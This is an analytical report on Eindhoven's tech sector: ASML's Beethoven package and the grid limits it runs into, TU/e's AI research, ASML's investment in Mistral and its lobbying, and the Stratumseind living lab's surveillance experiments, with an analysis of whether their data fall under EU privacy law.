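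In January 2026, after a record year, ASML announced 1,700 job cuts, mostly in the Netherlands. The cuts are weak evidence of whether it intends to leave, because ASML aimed them mainly at managers in its technology and IT departments and has expanded production since. But they show that the package gave the state no control over the number of jobs at the company.

Beethoven probably made it easier for ASML to put its next factory in Eindhoven, but it is unproven that it kept the company from leaving. The stronger defence of the spending is that the region keeps the homes, bus lanes and engineers whatever ASML does, which would not be true of a cash subsidy.

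### Homes without a power connection

The homes are now in doubt. Brabant's electricity grid is full, and since 1 July 2026 new rules have barred grid operators from reserving capacity for small users such as new houses, while giving ASML priority over them. In September it emerged that operators could not, for the time being, connect some 55,000 planned homes in the province, almost half of them in the Brainport region, according to Omroep Brabant's *Grootste partij trekt aan de bel over groei ASML* (2026). The region's share, roughly 25,000 homes, is more than Beethoven was supposed to add. Without a quick solution, three-quarters of the region's building plans could stall for years.

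PRO, the largest party on Eindhoven's council, asked the city's executive in October whether the city could stay in balance if 20,000 people came to work at the campus while homes and amenities fell behind. The party had voted for the campus in March, when the council approved the zoning plan by 35 votes to 6. Its council leader, Eva de Bruijn, says the consequences of the full grid were not known then.

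Before the new grid rules, ASML answered such worries by saying that its growth and the region's needs go together, which is why it helps pay for housing and transport. A better answer for the next few years is that the first 3,000 staff will need little new housing if most of them already work for ASML nearby. But the later phases would bring newcomers, and paying for housing won't help them if the homes can't get electricity. The original package promised only a study of grid shortages in the region, after which Brainport's development agency would look for solutions.

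Another objection concerns the source of the state's share. About €1.28 billion of it, nearly three-quarters, came from the National Growth Fund, which was set up to invest in the country's long-term earning power. The cabinet had frozen new applications to the fund the same month, with €8.2 billion left in it. Peter de With, a TU/e professor, welcomed Beethoven but argued in *Beethoven and the cheese slicer* (2024) that it only partly made up for the €5 to 8 billion the fund would otherwise have invested. The government's answer is that chips are exactly what the fund was for. That justifies the choice of Brainport, but projects elsewhere still lost their chance to apply.

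### AI research at the university

TU/e began spending its own money on AI five years before Beethoven. In July 2019 it announced the Eindhoven Artificial Intelligence Systems Institute (EAISI), with about €100 million over five years and fifty additional professors (TU/e, 2019). The institute was to specialise in AI for machines, such as robots and cars, because the region builds machines.

By March 2023 the university had filled 48 of the fifty posts in its hiring target, according to the institute's scientific director, Wim Nuijten, in TU/e's *For AI research Eindhoven is the place to be*. The term "professors" included assistant and associate professors. Nuijten counted 250 such staff working on AI in 2019. By 2024, TU/e's *Eindhoven Artificial Intelligence Systems Institute* put the number at 300, with 600 PhD candidates. The increase in staff is consistent with fifty appointments.

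The growth looks larger when measured from the 2019 announcement, which mentioned only about 100 scientists working on AI. Much of that difference comes from how the university labeled its work. Carlo van de Weijer, who leads the institute, said that much of what the university did in 2019 was AI that "we didn't always call" by that name.

University departments do most of EAISI's research, while the institute itself brings people together, writes proposals and finds money. In 2023 it was attracting €25 to 30 million a year in outside funding for about thirty projects. Its three research domains are data and algorithms, engineering systems, and humans and ethics, which it applies to health, mobility and industry.

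Nuijten gives a care robot as an example of a project that needs all three domains. Engineers must build an arm that can hand someone a glass of water, and the software must learn from the patient's personal data. Somebody must also decide which tasks the robot should not do. Nuijten would let a robot put a support stocking on a patient but does not yet trust one to give out medicines.

Philips, NXP and ASML are the institute's closest industrial partners. With NXP, TU/e researchers are working on radar chips that can tell a lamppost from, in Van de Weijer's words, "a lanky student". This is harder than it sounds. A car radar sends out radio waves at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, and sweeps the frequency upwards in short bursts. An echo that returns later lags further behind the sweep, and the size of the lag gives the distance. How finely the radar can separate two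 distances depends on how wide the sweep is:

distance resolution = speed of light / (2 × width of the sweep)

A radar sweep of 1 gigahertz gives a good range resolution of 15 centimetres, but angular resolution is weaker. The smallest angle a simple antenna array can separate is roughly the wavelength divided by the array's width. An array 10 centimetres wide manages about 0.039 radians, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so a lamppost and a student at that distance each appear as a single blob.

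Movement helps to tell a student from a lamppost. An object approaching at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v divided by the wavelength, or about 720 hertz at walking pace. A walking student's arms and legs swing faster and slower than the body, so the echo contains a spread of frequencies that changes with each step. A lamppost's echo has only the shift caused by the car's own motion. A neural network can learn these patterns from labelled recordings. A student who stands still is much harder to recognise, because the network can then use little except the strength and shape of the echo.

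TU/e's largest agreement with ASML concerns chips and is separate from EAISI. In 2024 the two agreed to invest more than €180 million over ten years, of which ASML pays over €80 million, as Cursor's *ASML and TU/e invest over 180 million euros in chip collaboration* reports. The money pays for a new cleanroom on campus and almost a hundred PhD students in fields relevant to the chip industry. The university had about 700 chip researchers and wanted to double that. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, called training talent the bottleneck for growth, so this deal, like Beethoven, mainly helps ASML expand where it is.

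### Machines for everyone else

Technological sovereignty is harder to test, partly because officials use the term loosely. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) describes an ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies while reducing strategic dependencies. Under this definition, Europe would need secure access to the technology and would also have to make much of it itself, although the Commission rules out isolation. The EU is far from achieving either. It relies on suppliers outside the bloc for over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure, and makes only about 10% of the world's chips.

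ASML's chokepoint makes others depend on Europe, but it does not by itself make Europe sovereign, because European companies that want advanced AI chips must still buy them from American designers. In September 2026 the Veldhoven company said it had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe that year and called on the EU to help create demand (Shilov, 2026, *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026*).

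European governments could threaten to withhold the machines to secure chips, but this would be risky against Washington because each machine contains an American light source. Their bargaining power would depend on other governments taking the threat seriously.

### ASML buys into Mistral

In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023 that builds large language models. ASML received about 11% of the company and became its largest shareholder. Dassen took a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, where he has an advisory role in strategy and technology decisions (ASML, 2025).

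ASML said it invested in Mistral to improve its machines. In *ASML CEO*, an interview with the Dutch financial newspaper FD, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said each machine generates about a terabyte of data a day, and existing software could use only part of it. ASML would never let its own or its customers' data leave the company, so it wanted a partner willing to adapt a model and run it inside ASML. He said sovereignty had "never been the goal".

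Few politicians saw the deal that way. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, called it a game-changer that "strengthens our digital sovereignty", in Reuters' *Analysis-ASML-Mistral AI deal boosts Europe tech hopes as Trump rivalry heats up* (2025). Van Gerven's *The Mistral deal* (2025) questions the distinction between business and politics, since helping European technology become independent is now good business for ASML. The company made a similar move in 2023, when it joined NXP and VDL in helping Smart Photonics, an Eindhoven maker of chips that work with light, raise €100 million. Fouquet also has a reason to play down politics, because his customers are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China.

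It can be argued that ASML's stake in Mistral serves European sovereignty whether or not ASML intended it to. European companies will increasingly rely on advanced AI models. American law can force American suppliers to hand over data stored abroad, and in June 2026 the US government limited foreign access to two advanced models from Anthropic, as Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. Mistral lets customers download its models and run them on their own servers, where no foreign government can switch them off. Mistral needs a lot of capital to keep up, and ASML supplied it.

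The June decision shows that depending on permission is a real danger. The argument is weaker when it moves from wanting a downloadable model to wanting a European one, because a bank could also run a Chinese open model such as DeepSeek's on its own servers, and nobody could switch that off either. A European developer adds some assurance that there will be a next version, built under European law. That assurance depends on Mistral's ability to stay near the frontier, and in September 2026 investors valued Anthropic at nearly 40 times as much as Mistral.

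Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies questioned the industrial link between ASML and Mistral. They did not think ASML needed to buy shares in Mistral, since thousands of companies use AI in product development without owning part of the developer. Bloomberg's reporters, writing in Gulf Times, noted that the two companies are "several layers removed from each other" in the AI supply chain. IO+ answers that the performance of an EUV machine increasingly depends on algorithms and data, which is true, but a contract could have covered that work. The shares make more sense as a bet on Mistral's value, as Fouquet expected the collaboration to make Mistral more valuable and ASML to gain from that.

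ASML's stake in Mistral has gained value on paper. Mistral raised another €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of about €21 billion. If Mistral had issued no other shares since ASML's original investment, that stake was then worth about €2 billion and had shrunk to around 9.5% of the company. These figures exclude whatever ASML bought in the new round, in which it also took part, according to Pulse 2.0's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion Series D At More Than €21 Billion Valuation*. The lead investors included Samsung, one of ASML's big customers, and the Scaleup Europe Fund. TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* reports that the European Commission set up this fund of roughly €5 billion so that large technology companies need not raise money abroad.

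Mistral's dependence on the United States is the more serious objection. Several American venture funds own shares, and so does Nvidia. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) lists Nvidia among the existing investors who joined the 2025 round. Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to spend billions on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. Minority shareholders cannot easily cut off a French customer, but the US government could cut off Mistral's supply of chips, because it controls exports of the Nvidia processors that Mistral uses to train its models. Processors already in European data centres would keep working after a ban, but Mistral would soon be unable to train competitive new models. ASML's investment lets Mistral buy more of these chips but does not reduce its dependence on them.

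### What the partnership has produced

ASML and Mistral began with fairly ordinary tasks. Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) lists analysis of machine logs, automatic writing of technical documents and AI agents that look for software faults. In June 2026, ASML (2026) reported that AI diagnostics in early pilots found certain faults more than 70% faster than before, while matching engineers' accuracy. If that means 70% less time, a ten-hour search would take three hours. The companies are also working on faster electron-beam inspection of wafers.

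In their most ambitious project, ASML and Mistral are trying to improve how engineers correct masks. Light spreads as it passes through the optics, so a square on the mask prints as a rounded blob and neighbouring lines distort each other. Software adjusts the mask's shapes beforehand to compensate, a step called optical proximity correction. It repeatedly simulates how the pattern will print, compares the result with the design and shifts the edges of the shapes, of which there are billions. Engineers write a recipe for each type of layer that tells the software how to do this. ASML has used AI to speed up the calculations for more than a decade, and it is now working with Mistral to produce better recipes in less time. In January 2026 it completed early validation of a first generative AI tool with a customer.

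These are plausible uses of a language model, and they show that the two companies have something to work on together, but they are small for a €1.3 billion investment. ASML has not said how many kinds of fault the 70% covers or how much machine time it saves. It also did not credit Mistral with some of the other gains it reported in June, such as better settings for the EUV light source. A well-adapted American model might have done as much, so the results are not a reason to buy a European one.

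### The Tech Creators Coalition

ASML and Mistral also lobby together. In May 2026 their chief executives and those of Airbus, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published a joint article in newspapers in eight countries (reproduced in ASML, 2026). They asked for simpler digital rules, easier mergers and a permanent forum with political leaders. The seven companies call themselves the European Tech Creators, or the Tech Creators Coalition, and have regular access to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, according to TNW's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*.

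They met her in late April. On 7 May the EU institutions provisionally agreed to postpone the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The German government had been pushing for lighter rules anyway, so it is uncertain how much the coalition influenced the decision. Watchdog groups and centre-left members of the European Parliament say the Commission has grown too close to the companies it regulates.

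In September the French and Dutch governments named the coalition as a partner in their plans for European technology. In a joint statement, they backed European content criteria in public procurement and more European work on frontier AI models (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Industry is to propose the projects while governments remove barriers. This is close to what Fouquet had asked for in June, when he warned the Commission against steering "strategic projects" itself (Sterling, *ASML CEO says EU Commission should not try to direct 'strategic projects'*).

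Procurement rules that favour European suppliers could reduce dependence by giving companies like Mistral customers. Fewer rules and easier mergers would help the seven companies even if Europe became no less dependent. But ASML is also a founding member of the Trusted Tech Alliance. According to heise online's *Trusted Tech Alliance*, American corporations dominate the group, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud.

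## The Stratumseind living lab and the limits of privacy law

Stratumseind is a nightlife street in the centre of Eindhoven, about 400 metres long, with some fifty pubs, snack bars and other venues. From mid-2014 to mid-2018 the city ran a living lab there, a public place where companies and researchers test technology on the people who happen to be present. The organisers said that nearly all the data they gathered were anonymous. If so, European data protection law hardly applied, because it covers only personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

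The fullest account of the lab is legal scholar Maša Galič's doctoral thesis, *Surveillance and privacy in smart cities and living labs* (2019). Her university, Tilburg, was a partner in the lab, and she interviewed the people who ran it. The municipality told her that visitor numbers had fallen since about 2010, and it blamed crime and vandalism. It partnered with the police, bar owners, landlords and breweries to reduce violence, but also to get visitors to stay longer and spend more.

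Philips, Atos, Intel, Cisco and smaller local firms took part, and the technology companies supplied equipment for a symbolic fee. Atos, a French IT company, hoped to sell the resulting system to other cities. An Eindhoven alderman said the main concern was to "open up Eindhoven as a laboratory for innovative companies".

### CityPulse: warning the police

CityPulse ran from 2015 to 2017 and was meant to warn the police of trouble before it started. The street had five video cameras, six sound sensors, an unknown number of sound cameras that could locate a noise, wifi trackers and a weather station. The lab added crime figures, beer deliveries, rubbish volumes, car park counts and tweets. Vodafone supplied the percentage of visitors from each town, with a week's delay. According to Vlassenrood in *Embassy of Data*, privacy law barred the city from collecting those figures itself but let it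 get them from a company.

The software counted people, tracked how they walked and looked for departures from the usual pattern. It then checked each anomaly against the other sources. If those sources agreed, it could send the police control room one of four messages, ranging from "nothing wrong" to "high risk situation". A person had to approve each message, a step the developers planned to remove but never did.

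CityPulse could detect a fight in progress, as an officer watching a camera can, but it never predicted one. The partners told Galič that this was partly because there had been too few fights to develop the system on. She reasonably asks why a street with so few fights needed so much surveillance. The tweets didn't help either, because there were few of them and the software rated most as neutral.

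Rare events also make false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose a system checks the street every five minutes for eight hours, a fight breaks out every second night, and the system detects every fight but raises a false alarm in 5% of its checks. It would produce about five false alarms a night and one real alarm every two nights, so only about one alarm in ten would be real.

Galič found no published evaluation of whether CityPulse reduced violence or costs.

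### De-escalate: calming people with light

The De-escalate project, led by researchers at TU/e and Philips, tested whether street lighting could calm people down. The city replaced the street's lamps with LEDs that could change colour, brightness and rhythm. In Security Management's *Living Lab Stratumseind*, Tinus Kanters, who managed the lab for the municipality, said experience in psychiatric isolation cells had shown that light can influence behaviour.

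The researchers had two mechanisms in mind. Dim, warm light tends to lower arousal, and slow orange pulses can slow a person's breathing. Bright, directed light makes people more self-aware and less anonymous, which may help them keep to their own standards. These mechanisms need opposite light levels, so they cannot be used together. The plan was to predict stress levels from crowding, weather, past incidents and football results, and to adjust the lamps before tempers rose.

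TU/e and Philips expected the lighting to reduce incidents considerably, according to Eindhoven News' *Anti-aggression lighting tested on Stratumseind*. The project won a national safety prize in 2014, its first year.

The best evidence on what the living lab achieved comes from Indre Kalinauskaite, a TU/e doctoral candidate who spent several nights a week on the street during two six-month periods. According to Cursor's *Home Stretch*, visitor questionnaires and lists of specific behaviours failed to capture the atmosphere. Having observers answer a fixed set of subjective questions worked better. Their answers agreed with one another and correctly pointed to about one in the morning as the time when most problems occurred.

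In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied the colour of the lamps, and observers reported a slightly better atmosphere under slightly warmer light. Kalinauskaite did not consider this solid evidence. The experiment measured observers' impressions, not violence, and the observers could see the colour of the light, which could have influenced their reports. In Cursor's *Light psychology in the wild*, Antal Haans, who was responsible for TU/e's light research there, also acknowledged the difficulty that many other things influence behaviour on a busy street.

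Kanters said in 2017 that the lighting had not influenced the atmosphere in practice, or at least not measurably. Incidents were falling, but so were visitor numbers, so fewer incidents did not necessarily mean that each visitor was less likely to encounter one.

### Trillion: reports from the public

Trillion was an EU-funded project to build an app that let residents report crimes and suspicious behaviour to the police. The app was tested in several countries. Users chose a type of incident, described it and could attach photographs or sound. Other users nearby received an alert, and the police could ask for more information or direct people at the scene.

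About 300 people tested the app in Eindhoven in April and May 2018 by sending reports that did not concern real incidents. Some would have been useful to the police, but others were complaints about people drinking beer or talking loudly, which is normal near a street of pubs. Galič worried that residents who already trusted the police would use the app most, and that some would report ethnic minorities for harmless behaviour.

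The project also promised to predict incidents, but its partners classified most of their results as confidential, and no effect on crime is publicly known. By November 2018 the app had disappeared from the Android store.

### Identifying, profiling and influencing

Trillion handled personal data, because users had to register with a name and contact details. The other two projects are harder to classify, because a city can do three things with sensors. It can identify a person, for example by matching a face to a name. It can profile a crowd, for example by rating it as tense because it is dense and loud. It can also influence people without knowing who they are, by changing the lights or sending officers.

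Galič gives an example of how CityPulse and De-escalate were supposed to work together. A couple quarrel outside a rock bar and break a glass. The cameras record them with blurred faces, and the sound sensors pick up the shouting. The software rates the risk as low because the street is otherwise quiet. Instead of alerting the police, it makes the lamps pulse slowly until the couple calm down, without anyone needing to know their names.

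Galič calls this atmospheric profiling, a term from a 2021 article she wrote with fellow legal scholar Raphaël Gellert. An individual profile describes one person, and a group profile describes people who share some trait. An atmospheric profile describes a place at a given moment, treating the people there as one element alongside others such as weather and noise. She develops the argument in *Atmospheric Profiling and Surveillance in the Stratumseind Living Lab* (Galič, 2024).

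### Were the data anonymous?

The city argues that the lab blurred or aggregated its data so that nobody could be identified, and that the data were therefore not personal and could be shared freely. This suited the city's wish for an open data network.

The first claim was true of most of the data, but Galič makes exceptions for the video and the wifi tracking. A camera has to capture a face before software can blur it, and capturing it already counts as processing personal data.

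The wifi trackers recorded each phone's MAC address, a number that identifies its wifi chip. The usual way to disguise this number is with a hash function, which turns it into a code that cannot be directly reversed. But there are only 2 to the 48th power possible addresses, about 281 trillion, so a computer that tests ten billion a second can find the matching one in under eight hours. A secret key prevents this, but the same phone still gets the same code every time it passes, so its owner's movements remain visible. Newer phones make tracking harder by changing their address regularly. The lab's partners said the addresses were anonymised, but Vlassenrood reports that the city had switched the trackers off because nobody had found a satisfactory way to anonymise the data.

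The second claim is correct as a statement of law, but a person can be identifiable without being named. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, identifiability depends on all the means that the holder of the data or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. Information can also relate to people without being about them. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect.

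Nadezhda Purtova, a legal scholar then at Tilburg, argued in *The law of everything* (2018) that even the lab's rainfall data could be personal data. The lab recorded rainfall on Stratumseind to influence people's behaviour, so the data related to them by purpose. Visitors were identifiable because the partners also had video, voice and wifi data, and because a system meant to deal with offenders implies that someone will identify them.

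Her first step is sound, but her second is weaker when applied to rainfall. Rainfall doesn't distinguish one visitor from another, and if the trackers are off and the faces blurred, little remains to connect it to anyone. Galič's chapter reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to hers, that data protection law probably did not cover most of what the lab did because it worked without identifying anyone.

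A sound level is a better test of what counts as personal data than rain. If a sensor records shouting outside a particular bar at ten past one and the police send two officers in response, the reading relates to the people shouting, by purpose and by effect. The officers can ask for their names, and the police have their own cameras, which do not blur faces. Galič would treat any later use of those cameras as a separate operation. That works when officers arrive in time to prevent a fight and identify nobody. It is less convincing once a fight has started, because the alert's only use is then to lead the police to particular people. Such an alert is probably personal data, at least in the hands of the police, although the street's average sound level for the month is not.

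The third claim, that the data could safely be public, is hard to reconcile with the first, because the more people hold a dataset, the more likely one of them can match it with other information. Purtova cites a study of 1.1 million people's credit card records, without names, in which knowing where someone had been on four occasions was enough to pick out 90% of cardholders. This risk is high for records of individual movements and low for monthly totals covering a whole street.

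### If everything is personal data, or nothing is

Purtova supports a broad definition for now, because data that can affect people should trigger some protection. But she worries about a future in which sensors are everywhere. Under the GDPR, an organisation must define its purpose, find a legal basis, keep data accurate and be able to prove that it complies. She expects that if all of this applied to every thermometer, companies would buy certificates instead of thinking about harm, and regulators would enforce the rules selectively.

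She thinks lawmakers could narrow the definition of personal data, match the duties to the risk, or stop distinguishing personal data from other data and regulate harm from information directly. She thinks the last option deserves serious thought, starting with a duty to assess the likely impact of any automated processing. This duty would suit Stratumseind well, since the organisers would have had to examine the effects of the lighting whether or not they could identify anyone under it. A law based on harm would be harder to enforce, because "harm" is at least as vague as "personal data".

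The GDPR already partly takes the second option. An organisation that does not need to identify people does not have to collect extra data just to answer their requests, and it must carry out a full impact assessment only when the risk is high. The overload Purtova predicts is therefore a reason to adjust the duties, but not necessarily to narrow the definition.

If none of the lab's data were personal, visitors would have no right under the GDPR to know about the sensors, see the data or object. The privacy regulator would have no grounds to step in. Visitors could still rely on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, but they would have to go to court, and they would be unlikely to sue if they had not noticed the sensors.

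Galič points out that lighting has only a weak influence when it treats everyone alike. Manipulation works best when it exploits a particular person's weaknesses, which requires personal data. The law is therefore most likely to miss the least effective kind of influence. This is somewhat reassuring about the lighting, but not about police alerts, which can have serious consequences for people the system has never identified.

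### Consent, signs and behaving normally

Nobody asked visitors for consent. The GDPR does not always require it, because a municipality can also process personal data to carry out a public task. But the municipality must then tell people what it is doing, and Galič found that no sign on the street did so during the lab's lifetime. The lab had an office there with screens showing live data, but passers-by could easily overlook it.

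The city's best answer is that the law requires no notice about data that are not personal. This argument applies to the rain gauge but not to the cameras or wifi trackers. It also leaves open whether a city should experiment on people without telling them, which university researchers normally may not do. A sign might have spoiled the lighting experiment by changing how people behaved, but the researchers could have posted a general notice that left out the dates and colours.

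Kanters, the lab's manager, told the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research body that studies technology and society, that no rules existed for the use of data. He said one could conclude that the city should just go ahead, "but that is the wrong starting point", so Eindhoven had drawn up its own data principles. He deserves credit for seeing the need for principles, but his claim that no rules existed was wrong by 2019, when the GDPR had applied for a year. It shows how completely he regarded the lab's data as outside the regulation.

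Another objection is that people who know or suspect they are being measured may change their behaviour, for example by avoiding a demonstration or a noisy group of friends. The lab's partners never defined "deviant behaviour" precisely, and "escalated" behaviour included screaming. City documents also mentioned using stimuli to liven up a sleepy street. Since the partners wanted visitors to spend more, the same lamps could in principle have been used to encourage drinking, though there is no evidence that anyone did this.

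### The Enschede fine

Enschede, in the east of the Netherlands, also used sensors that picked up the wifi signals of phones in its centre. In 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the municipality €600,000. Enschede said it only wanted to count people, and the regulator had no evidence that it had followed anyone. But the system stored a unique code for each phone over a long period, so the regulator concluded that someone could work out a person's habits, such as where they lived or worked.

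Enschede challenged the fine and won in the district court, which held that the regulator had not adequately proved that the data were personal.

The codes in Enschede came from individual phones, so they are much more likely to count as personal data than a noise reading or a head count. If a regulator struggles to prove that the codes are personal data, it would have even more trouble proving it for most of Stratumseind's data. Even so, the fine suggests that Eindhoven was wise to turn off its trackers.

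### How EU law would treat the lab now

The Court of Justice has since made the definition of personal data depend more clearly on who holds the data. In September 2025 it ruled on a case in which an EU banking authority had passed coded comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that the comments could be personal data for the authority, which held the key, without being personal data for Deloitte. The authority still had to tell people in advance who would receive their comments.

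On this approach, head counts from Stratumseind would not be personal data for a software company that could not trace them to anyone. That argument is weaker for the city. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the court held that data can become personal for the organisation that passes them on if the recipient can reasonably identify people. A city is in much the same position when it alerts the police to a particular group at a particular door.

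The European Commission proposed changing this in November 2025. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. That would greatly strengthen Eindhoven's defence, since the city could treat alerts as anonymous in its own hands even when it sends them to the police. The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition.

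The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, would add little protection. Since February 2025 it has banned some manipulative systems, but only if they seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Warmer street lighting falls well short of that threshold. The Act also bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but CityPulse rated a street, not individual people.

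The Act's rules on emotion recognition come closer to covering the lab, because Galič lists stress in people's voices among the data it collected. The Act treats most systems that infer emotions from biometric data as high-risk, and the duties for these systems are now due to apply from December 2027. But it defines biometric data as a kind of personal data, so the city could again argue that its data is not personal. Detecting that someone is shouting counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer a feeling.

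### What became of the sensors

The lab officially closed in mid-2018, but some of its work continued until at least 2020, according to Galič's chapter. That year Oddity.ai, a Dutch company whose software looks for violence in camera images, described a pilot on the street. The city also tried using the smell of oranges to calm people. In 2019 Galič could not find out what would happen to the lighting system or the stored data.

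Stratumseind was only one part of the city's sensor network. For an exhibition, Vlassenrood mapped hundreds of data points in Eindhoven, in eleven categories that included municipal cameras, air quality, and waste and water management. Most of these measure things rather than people, and few residents would object to a sensor in a bin. But the municipal cameras record people directly, and the city cannot call their images anonymous.
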